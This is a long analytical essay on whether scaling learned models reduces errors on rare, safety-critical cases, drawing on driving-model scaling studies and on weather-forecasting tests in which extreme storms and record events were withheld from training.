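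Liu and Feng's own example is a model that learns to test a car by steering the surrounding traffic into dangerous manoeuvres. It fits the assumptions better than learning to drive does, because normal traffic contains almost nothing that teaches this task. Liu and Feng trained the model with dense reinforcement learning. They also point out that the problem grows as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

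### The signal-to-noise argument

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) base their argument on the idea that normal examples could keep disturbing a trained model if their labels were partly random. The two lead Mobileye, which sells driving systems that compete with end-to-end ones, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that end-to-end learning scales badly.

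A driver often has several safe choices, such as merging left or right, but the data record only the one the driver made. Even if a model has correctly learned that both are equally good, each new example moves its parameters towards favouring one of them, and these movements add up to a random walk.

Consider a rare case with probability p. After T training steps with one example each, the case has appeared about pT times, and each time it has moved the relevant parameter in the right direction. The signal is therefore about pT. A random walk of T steps covers a distance of about √T, but in a problem with d dimensions only about 1/√d of each random movement points in the direction that matters for this case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and the ratio of signal to noise is

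pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The model can learn the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about one, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d·p²).

If p is one in a million and d is 1,000, the model needs a billion steps, during which the case appears 1,000 times. A case ten times rarer requires 100 billion steps and 10,000 appearances, because each example takes ten times as long to appear and the model needs ten times as many.

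Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then add up the cases. They rank the rare cases from most to least common and assume that the probability of the i-th is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail, because the probabilities shrink more slowly. A model that has learned only the first i cases still faces a total probability of about i^(1−β) from the rest, which is its error ε. Rewriting the probability of the i-th case in terms of ε gives p ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)), and putting this into the requirement for T gives

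ε ≈ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), if d stays fixed.

For β = 2, error falls as T^(−1/4), so cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. For β = 1.25, a heavier tail, error falls as T^(−1/10), and the same cut takes 10 billion times as much.

Label noise accounts for only part of this. Even without label noise, a model would need about 1/p steps to see a case once. The exponents would then be 1/2 and 1/5, and under the heavier tail, cutting error tenfold would still take 100,000 times as much data.

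### Testing the argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make their most consequential assumption in the appendix. They allow the correct answer for each rare case to be chosen at random, independently of the others, and they place the clue to each answer in a separate direction. Learning 999 of these cases therefore doesn't help a model answer the thousandth. The construction rules out transfer between rare cases, so it can't be evidence that transfer fails in real driving.

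Their noise estimate is also limited because it applies only while common examples still activate the units for rare cases, and the appendix doesn't work out how long that lasts. In the network they describe as solving their problem, common examples leave those units switched off. A switched-off unit of this type receives no correction, so common examples can no longer disturb it.

The argument also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every parameter. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter based on the size of its recent gradients. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and divided the words into ten groups by frequency, each making up about a tenth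 of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

They found the same pattern in images. They took a standard dataset of handwritten digits, which has ten classes with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes with five images each. The new images were copies of old ones with a small barcode in the corner. Plain gradient descent hardly learned the rare classes, but Adam learned both the rare and the common ones.

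This is good evidence that the training method affects how fast a model learns rare classes, but it doesn't refute the noise argument. Kunstner and colleagues found that plain gradient descent lagged even when it used all the data at every step, so sampling noise wasn't the cause. Adam helps when the corrections for rare classes are too small, but if they are noisy, it rescales a parameter's signal and noise together, which leaves their ratio about the same. They also measured how well the models fitted their training examples, which can improve through memorisation. And the rare classes together made up a large share of their data, unlike dangerous situations in driving data.

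### Scaling exponents

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their formula with a measurement they attribute to the Chinchilla scaling law, which is named after a language model. They report that error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they calculate that cutting error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times as much.

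The Chinchilla paper gives much higher exponents. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their average loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model trains on. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the loss that even a perfect model would have because nobody can predict text exactly.

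Later work has raised the exponents slightly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting a model's parameters and found no significant difference in the fit.

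The figure below 0.1 probably comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reported exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Its formulas have no term for irreducible loss. A model's loss curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss, so fitting a formula without that term gives an exponent that is too low. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the term out can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

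The correction raises the exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, so cutting the data-dependent part of the loss a hundredfold takes about 300,000 times as much data instead of about 14 million times as much. That is still impractical, so the broad warning about diminishing returns still holds. But the exponents describe average loss on text, and they can't show how quickly a car's fatal errors become rarer.

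The correction also removes the apparent match between the theory and the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1. To get 0.28 or 0.37 from their formula, β would have to be about 2.3 or 3.8, a lighter tail than the β = 2 they suggest for natural language. Kunstner and colleagues use the common assumption that the k-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to β = 1. At that value the formula predicts no improvement at all, yet language models improve steadily. (Words may not be the right unit, since a model could treat whole phrases or ideas as its cases.)

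*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), offers a rival explanation of the exponents. They predict the data exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. They report that their predictions closely match the results for models trained on two datasets, without adjusting any free parameters. Slow improvement on text may therefore have a cause other than noisy labels and a heavy tail, although these could still explain slow improvement in driving.

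### Transfer between rare cases

The best reason to expect scale to help is that real rare cases overlap. A mattress, a ladder and a dead deer on the road look different, but a car should brake for or steer around all of them. Suppose that a thousand kinds of debris each turn up once in a billion situations, so that each has probability p = 10⁻⁹. A model that learned to avoid solid objects in general, rather than learning each kind separately, could treat them all as one case with p = 10⁻⁶. The signal-to-noise argument makes the number of required steps proportional to 1/p², so this pooling cuts it by a factor of a million.

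Mobileye's own remedy depends on such overlap. The companion post describes Meteor, an in-house AI agent that looks for a common cause behind a model's failures, finds or generates more examples of it, and trains the model on them. In one illustration, Meteor hypothesises that a pedestrian detector relies too much on seeing a head, torso and legs, so it searches for people in draped clothing and people whose feet are hidden by a car's bonnet. If one correction can fix all of these cases, they share structure that the appendix assumes is absent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no figures for how much Meteor reduces error.

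Broad pretraining could supply more of this shared structure. The internet text and images used to train a model probably include floods, overturned lorries and escaped horses, even if its driving data contain none. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua include such foundation models among the techniques that improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Liu and Feng also consider them promising but warn that they sometimes generate false information.

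Some measurements suggest that gains from scale transfer to unfamiliar data, though they don't show transfer between catastrophes. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. As scale increased, loss fell in step on the familiar and unfamiliar text, but it stayed higher on the unfamiliar text by a roughly constant amount.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models at Waymo to predict the movements of other road users, then tested them on predicting the path of Waymo's own car, which they had left out of training. Ten miles of observing other road users was as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's human driver. All the data came from sensors on Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

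Overlap can also mislead a model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention models that decide whether to stop based on what other drivers do rather than on the reason for stopping. This works in most traffic but fails when the other drivers haven't noticed the hazard. More ordinary data could strengthen this reliance on other drivers, because following them is nearly always right in that data.

### Waymo's measurements

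The dispute needs measurements of how error on rare cases changes with scale. Waymo's researchers have published two studies that come close.

In their main experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on 5.6 million miles of human driving. Each model saw five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. As training computation grew, the loss fell along a power law towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits in their data. They found that, for the same computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more data. One explanation they suggest is that a model needs many examples to capture less common kinds of driving.

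Good prediction doesn't guarantee good driving, so the researchers also had the models drive a simulated car through 30-second scenarios they had chosen to be interesting and varied. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation grew. This is evidence that scale improves driving in difficult scenes, and the comparison is well controlled because all the models share a design and training method.

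The results from Baniodeh and colleagues don't settle what happens in rare cases. The count of failures could fall because the cars hesitate less, even if they collide just as often. The results are separated by type of road user but not by how rare the situation is. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for failures. Catastrophes are also very rare over 5.6 million miles. At 2013 national rates, human drivers would have had about 11 reported crashes and 0.06 deaths over that distance.

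In the other study, *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present 4,021 short recordings from Waymo's cars of unusual scenes, including flocks of birds, a falling scooter and construction workers directing traffic. They say such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving. The figure comes from a search of 6.4 million miles, in which an automated filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it kept.

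The eleven categories therefore account for about one mile in 3,100. A particular scene, such as a flooded road with a cyclist on it, may be far rarer. But the eleven categories together are about 30,000 times more common than fatal crashes, which occur about once in 92 million miles. The dataset is therefore a test of unusual driving and contains little direct evidence about catastrophes.

Xu and colleagues scored planners by having experts rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A planner gets the rating of the path it follows most closely, with a reduction if it strays too far, but never less than 4. This floor hides severe errors. A planner that drove perfectly in 65% of scenes and made severe errors in the other 35% would average 7.9, the same as one that drove fairly well in all of them.

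Xu and colleagues tested successive improvements to a planner based on Google's Gemini Flash, a general model of language and images. The starting version scored 7.14. Training on the unusual scenes raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. These gains are small, but there were only 2,037 training scenes, so they are weak evidence of what training on a hundred times as many would do.

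The planners that other teams submitted give mixed evidence on scale and pretraining:

| Planner | Type | Driving data used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Language model | WOD-E2E and one other dataset | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | WOD-E2E and one other dataset | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Language model | WOD-E2E only | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | WOD-E2E and three others | 7.72 |
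| AutoVLA | Language model | WOD-E2E and two others | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | Not stated | 7.54 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that extra data clearly help planners based on language models, perhaps because those planners reason in words before choosing a path. The table supports this only weakly, since HMVLM used the least data of the three and still beat AutoVLA. The teams also used different training methods, and Poutine's team trained it directly on the score. Across 19 submissions, a smaller average distance from the path the car actually took was only loosely correlated with a better score. This is a good reason not to judge planners by distance alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because both measures cover the same unusual scenes.

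Neither study tracks error at several levels of rarity as scale increases. The mixture of training data may matter as much as the amount. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found large gains from giving long-tail scenarios a greater share of the training data.

### Plotting error by frequency

A developer could get the missing measurement by grouping test cases by how common they are and plotting each group's error against scale. Kunstner and colleagues' plots are a good example, although they show progress over training time rather than across models of different sizes.

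The developer should fix the frequency bands before seeing any results. One band might hold situations that occur at least once every 1,000 miles, another those that occur once every 1,000 to 100,000 miles, and a third anything rarer. Grouping situations takes judgement, because any scene is unique if described in enough detail. The developer should also record how often each kind of situation appears in the training data, since selective collection can make a rare hazard common there. For a model pretrained on the internet, this may be impossible to count.

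Next, the developer trains a family of models that differ only in scale, changing the amount of data and the number of parameters separately. More driving data bring more examples of rare cases, while a larger model can only make better use of the examples it has. Every band needs its own test set, kept out of training, and the measure should be severe errors instead of average distance. On logarithmic axes, the curve for a rare band could take several shapes:

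| Rare-band error as scale grows | Likely meaning | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as steeply as common-band error | Skills carry over from common cases | Keep scaling, and check rarer bands |
| Stays level, then falls | The model needs a minimum number of examples | Collect more examples of those cases |
| Falls, but less steeply | The gap between the bands widens in relative terms | Stop using average error as a guide to rare cases |
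| Levels off well above zero | Sensors, labels or training data lack something | Change the inputs or the data |
| Rises | The model relies more on habits that fail in rare cases | Use the smaller model or retrain |

The point at which a level error curve starts to fall could help decide between the theories. If a case ten times rarer than another needs a hundred times as much data before it starts to improve, the signal-to-noise argument is right about the 1/p² requirement. If it needs only ten times as much, the delay was just the time it took for enough examples to appear. If cases of very different rarity all start to improve together, what the model learns from some cases probably helps it with the others.

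Situations absent from the training data need a separate test category, which developers have to create deliberately by withholding cases from training, as weather researchers do with the strongest storms. Good performance in that category would be better evidence of transfer than any trend among cases the model has already seen.

The plot is unreliable in the rarest bands because they contain too few test cases. Measuring an error rate of 1% to within 20% takes about 96 errors, or 9,600 cases. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, collecting that many cases on the road would take 9.6 billion miles. A fleet with Waymo's 271 million miles would have met the situation about 271 times, and a model with a 1% error rate would have made about three errors. The 95% interval for its error rate would run from about 0.2% to 3.2%, so a larger model could halve the error rate in that band without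 the plot showing it.

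## Testing a learned model on extremes it never saw

Weather forecasting has a long enough record that researchers can deliberately withhold some cases from training. The standard training set is ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining decades of observations with a physical model. AI weather models typically train on a span of years starting in 1979, and researchers test them on later years not used in training, for which the actual weather is known.

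Forecasting also has numerical models, which calculate the weather from equations of motion instead of learning from examples. They calculate record-breaking weather the same way as any other weather. If a learned model and a numerical one both miss a storm, the storm may have been hard to predict, but if only the learned model misses it, the likely cause is the way it learned. The two methods are not fully separate, since *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI weather models take their training data, and generally their starting conditions, from physical models. Driving has no comparable method because there are no equations for predicting what a pedestrian will do.

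*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed studies, describes an early version of the test. In this 2019 experiment, Scher and Messori used the Lorenz-63 equations, a highly simplified model of air circulation. A neural network trained on the system's full range reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of that range from the training data, the network did very badly in the missing part.

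### Removing the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on a real forecasting model, FourCastNet. This neural network takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It builds a forecast of several days by using each prediction as the next input.

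The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot from the 1979 to 2015 training data in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out nearly all the cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that ends at 5. It also removed a quarter of the snapshots, and a model might do worse because it had less to learn from. They therefore built a control set of the same size and mix of seasons by deleting other snapshots at random and keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean.

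| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random control | 25%, at random, none with strong storms | About as good as Full |
| No strong storms | The 25% with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Far too weak |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Those with such pressures in that ocean | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
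| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressures in that ocean | Storms there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

They trained five models on each set, starting from different random parameters, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky start. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They did not fine-tune an existing FourCastNet, which would have taken much less computation, because that model would already have learned from the storms they wanted to exclude.

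Sun and colleagues tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that they count as Category 5, meaning that central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They forecast each storm from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, as forecasters do to estimate uncertainty. With five models per training set, this gave 255 forecasts per storm for each set.

The difference is clearest for Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a single day in September 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control models had Lee's central pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

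The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would intensify for about a day, until its pressure neared 988 hPa, and then barely strengthen further. If the forecast began after the pressure had fallen below that level, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

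This failure is dangerous because people in the storm's path would have prepared for only a Category 3 hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable. The 51 starting points are meant to reveal uncertainty, but here they all led to the same wrong answer.

The problem did not show up in the usual scores either. The models trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the models trained on all the data. A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, so a model can learn to predict a hurricane's path without having seen a strong one.

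The results for single oceans are more encouraging. Models that had seen strong storms in other oceans predicted that every test storm in the withheld ocean would intensify. In the Western Pacific, they did about as well as the full models on 3 of the 13 storms. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly encode location, so a model could have learned each ocean separately.

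Yet strong storms of another kind did not help. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, from winter storms in the middle latitudes. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water, and their winds relate to their pressure differently. The model seems to need training examples of the same process at that strength, rather than just examples of equally low pressure.

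This bears on the hope that rare cases share enough structure for a model to learn them together. FourCastNet generalized from storms in one ocean to storms in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones. If driving models behave similarly, footage of flooded roads in one country should help with floods in another, but footage of shallow puddles may help little with deep water.

The experiment covers one model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early design, partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to share the limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. They add that a model might be able to learn some other extremes from weaker examples. The gap was also wide because Categories 3 and 4 were removed from the training data as well, so the models had to extrapolate from 988 hPa to below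 970. A model trained on Category 4 storms might have managed to extrapolate to Category 5.

### Records that fell after training

Removing data requires retraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every leading model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead tested finished models on weather records set after the models' training data ended. For each land grid point and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in a later year counted as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

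The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, although Pangu-Weather was less accurate on temperature. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

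The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on each model's forecasts, near the most extreme value in its training data for that place. HRES showed this effect far less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. They attribute the difference to HRES's physical equations, which hold beyond the historical range.

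The AI models also tended to predict records at the same places and times as one another. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same data. If so, a second learned model would be a poor backup, for the same reason that a second version of a program is. But two accurate models would also agree with each other, so the agreement is only weak evidence of shared mistakes.

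### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues chose their test cases based on the weather that occurred, which creates a statistical problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a record every day will be right on every record day. A test limited to those days would rank this person first, although the forecasts are useless.

The same kind of test can make an excellent forecast look bad. Suppose that a day's departure from normal temperature has two parts that both follow bell curves. The best possible forecast captures the first part, which has a standard deviation of 4°C. Nobody can predict the second, which has a standard deviation of 2°C. Days that turn out extremely hot tend to be days on which the unpredictable part also pushed upwards. On average, the predictable part then accounts for

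4² / (4² + 2²) = 80%

of the departure. On days that end up 10°C above normal, the best possible forecast is therefore 2°C too low on average, and on days 15°C above normal it is 3°C too low. Its error grows in proportion to the extreme, much as GraphCast's did, even though it has no trouble with extrapolation.

Zhang and colleagues took several precautions against this problem. They also reported errors over all days, because a model that constantly exaggerated would do badly on that measure. They measured precision, the share of predicted records that really happened, and recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. Predicting records everywhere raises recall but sharply lowers precision. To avoid penalizing cautious models, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down by multiples of their usual variation and compared precision and recall at every setting. HRES still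 had the better precision at any given recall.

For their last check, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, taking the occasions on which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. Together, these checks make it unlikely that HRES did better merely by overpredicting extremes.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is unfair for another reason. The three AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the ways the weather might develop. That average is smoother than the weather on any real day, whereas HRES simulates a single outcome and keeps its peaks.

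Smoothing explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it is a poorer explanation for their larger errors on the records that occurred. In the temperature example, an ideal simulation would add its own random part to the predictable part, and this random part would be unrelated to how the real weather turned out. On days 15°C above normal, the simulation would therefore also be 3°C too low on average, with extra scatter. Something else must explain HRES's smaller bias.

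The choice of reference data is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment each forecast starts. When they scored the operational AI models and HRES against a common reference, they used HRES's analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid with each reference in turn. In forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models did better than HRES when scored against ERA5 and worse when scored against HRES's analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The finding by Zhang and colleagues is therefore fairly solid for wind but uncertain for temperature.

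### Forecasts that allow for several outcomes

For safety, a model's best guess matters less than whether its forecast included the dangerous outcome as a possibility. Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts meant to cover the plausible outcomes. If 5 of 50 forecasts break the record, the forecast probability of a record is 10%. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to forecast records poorly too, because they learn from the same history. Two preprints from October 2026 tested this by comparing AI ensembles with ECMWF's numerical ensemble, IFS-ENS, over land in 2022.

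Wessel and colleagues counted how often a heat record exceeded the temperature predicted by every member of an ensemble, so that anyone relying on the ensemble would have seen no chance of the actual temperature. This happened with 39–45% of records for IFS-ENS, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for another Google model, WeatherGen.

Learning may not be the main reason for this large difference. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to IFS-ENS, fitted on its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the corrected ensemble missed only 9–16%. Most of the original misses therefore came from an ensemble that was too narrow and somewhat off-centre, which is easy to correct. The AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also count false alarms. At weather stations, the AI ensembles completely missed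 50–52% of records and IFS-ENS missed 62–63%. A miss rate of one in two is far from a safety guarantee, although a forecast for a whole grid cell perhaps can't match the peak at one thermometer.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their main score covers every day, including those without a record, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses and avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Two days ahead, all four beat IFS-ENS by 18–34% on heat records and by 34–41% on cold records. Three also did better on wind, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse. When they raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the old record, the advantage on heat grew to 55–62%.

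Most of that growth came from days when the extreme heat did not occur. IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and the AI models gained by raising fewer false alarms. At the level of the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from days without a record. On record days, its overall error was 3% larger than IFS-ENS's, and on the most extreme days it was 18% larger, although the last figure rests on only 28 cases. For extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 predicted the events themselves better, with about half the tail error of IFS-ENS.

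A public weather service has good reason to value fewer false alarms, because people stop listening to warnings that don't come true. But someone assembling a safety proof needs to know the model's error on days when the extreme occurs, and even a well-designed combined score can hide that error.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for tropical cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probability forecasts of a storm's position than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. An operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models also improved on IFS-ENS by more around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect if they handled only ordinary weather well.

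FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. This matches the FourCastNet result, where removing strong storms from the training data ruined forecasts of intensity but not of track. The tests differ, though, because FGN had seen plenty of strong cyclones in training, and the 41 storms include ordinary hurricanes as well as the most violent ones. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the weak winds are partly due to ERA5, which itself understates peak winds. They also selected storms that they knew had formed, so the study doesn't measure how often the models forecast storms that never appear.

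### New to a place or new to the world

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that a storm on 16 April 2024 dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and up to 259.5 mm elsewhere in the country. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had nothing close to this in their training data for the region, but they forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, at roughly twice the largest amount in that data.

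*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines the Dubai case. Some of the team also took part in removing the cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. In Messori and colleagues' summary of the team's explanation, the models had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world and applied this to Dubai. The team calls this translocation, as distinct from extrapolation, which means forecasting something stronger than any training example. Translocation also let FourCastNet forecast Atlantic hurricanes after learning from those in other oceans.

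One storm can't show how dependable this ability is. Axios' *Dubai's record-shattering "rain bomb" has clear climate change ties* (2024) reported that weather models had shown the threat of heavy rain several days ahead, so this storm was probably not an especially hard case. GraphCast does much worse on the Indian monsoon. In *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026), the heaviest downpours, approaching 100 mm a day, contribute noticeably to the observed rainfall in all four regions studied but almost nothing to the rainfall GraphCast forecasts.

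Translocation also affects how to interpret the record studies. A temperature that is unprecedented in London in July may be unremarkable in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this, and it applies equally to the records that Zhang and colleagues counted. Good performance on local records shows that an AI ensemble can handle events that are new to a place. Among these studies, only the FourCastNet experiment removed a kind of event from the training data for the tropics worldwide, and the model failed in that test.

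The term "gray swan" needs care because an event can be missing from the local record even when the model has learned from similar events elsewhere in its training data. Before calling a test case unseen, a tester should search the whole training set for events that work the same way and are at least as strong.

### Extrapolation and scale

None of these studies varies model size or the amount of data in a controlled way. Sun and colleagues trained one design at one size. Their random control used a quarter less data, but it kept every strong storm, and scaling experiments usually cover factors of ten or more. Over that small range, what the data contained mattered far more than how much there was. Removing a quarter of the snapshots at random made no noticeable difference, but removing the quarter with strong storms ruined the forecasts of how strong Category 5 cyclones would become.

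The other studies compare finished models that differ in many ways. Chalumeau and colleagues list the sizes of the models they compare. FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model in the removal experiment, has 711 million parameters, and GenCast has about 57 million. On storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast gave the better track forecast 62% of the time, but FourCastNet 3 made smaller errors in peak wind for about the first six days. The two models learn by different methods, and GenCast uses much more computation per forecast, so neither result isolates the effect of size.

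The weather experiments therefore test whether learned models fail outside their training data, but not whether larger models would fail less. Someone who believes in scale could fairly object that FourCastNet is small and dated, and these experiments don't refute that.

Combining the removal test with the scaling plot described earlier could settle whether scale improves extrapolation. A laboratory would train the same design at five sizes, with five copies of each size on the data without strong storms and five on the random control. If each model took 28 processor-days to train, as the original FourCastNet did, the 50 runs would take 1,400 processor-days, and the larger sizes would need more. Scale would be improving extrapolation if the gap between the two versions narrowed as the models grew, but not if the gap stayed the same while both versions got better at ordinary weather.

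The amount of data is harder to increase. There is only one atmosphere to observe, and FourCastNet's training data covers 37 years of it. Recording ten times as much would take until the 24th century, so any large increase has to come from simulated weather.

### Designing a withheld-extremes test

The same method could work in fields other than weather. Suppose a developer wants to know how a driving model would handle a large animal on the road if its training data had included none.

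Choosing what to withhold is difficult because similar cases can remain in the training data. If the developer removes horses but leaves in cattle and deer, the model may do well by translocation, as FourCastNet did between oceans. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model can handle an animal unlike any it trained on, so the developer should train one version without horses and another without any large animals. When severity has several dimensions, the developer can use a combination of them to decide what to withhold. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) used duration and peak intensity together to withhold 96 storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey.

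The removal also has to be complete. Deleting horses from the driving data achieves little if the model started from a network pretrained on internet images, which include thousands of horses. Leaks can be easy to overlook. The operational GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on data from 2020 had been fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. The leak favoured GraphCast, which still lost, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion, but it would be a serious flaw in a test that a model passed.

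The developer then trains a second model as a matched control, deleting the same number of clips at random, with the same mix of seasons, times of day and types of road, but keeping all the animals. Without this control, a poor result could come from having less data, and a good one could mean only that the test was easy. The developer trains several copies of each version from different random starts. The difference in performance between the two versions on the withheld cases is then the effect of never having seen such an animal.

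The developer should report separate scores for ordinary driving, for milder cases that stayed in the training data, such as dogs and foxes, and for the withheld cases. The two versions will probably score about the same on ordinary driving, as Sun and colleagues' models did on global weather, but that wouldn't show that the car can handle the withheld cases. Separate measures within the withheld cases can show more, because a car might predict correctly where a horse is heading and still misjudge how soon it has to brake, just as the weather models got a storm's path right and its strength wrong.

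The test set also needs scenes in which no animal gets in the way, such as a horse behind a fence or a large bush beside the road. Otherwise a car that brakes for everything will score best, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. The developer should choose all the scenes before seeing how either model behaves, and should score both against the same reference, preferably one that neither model learned from.

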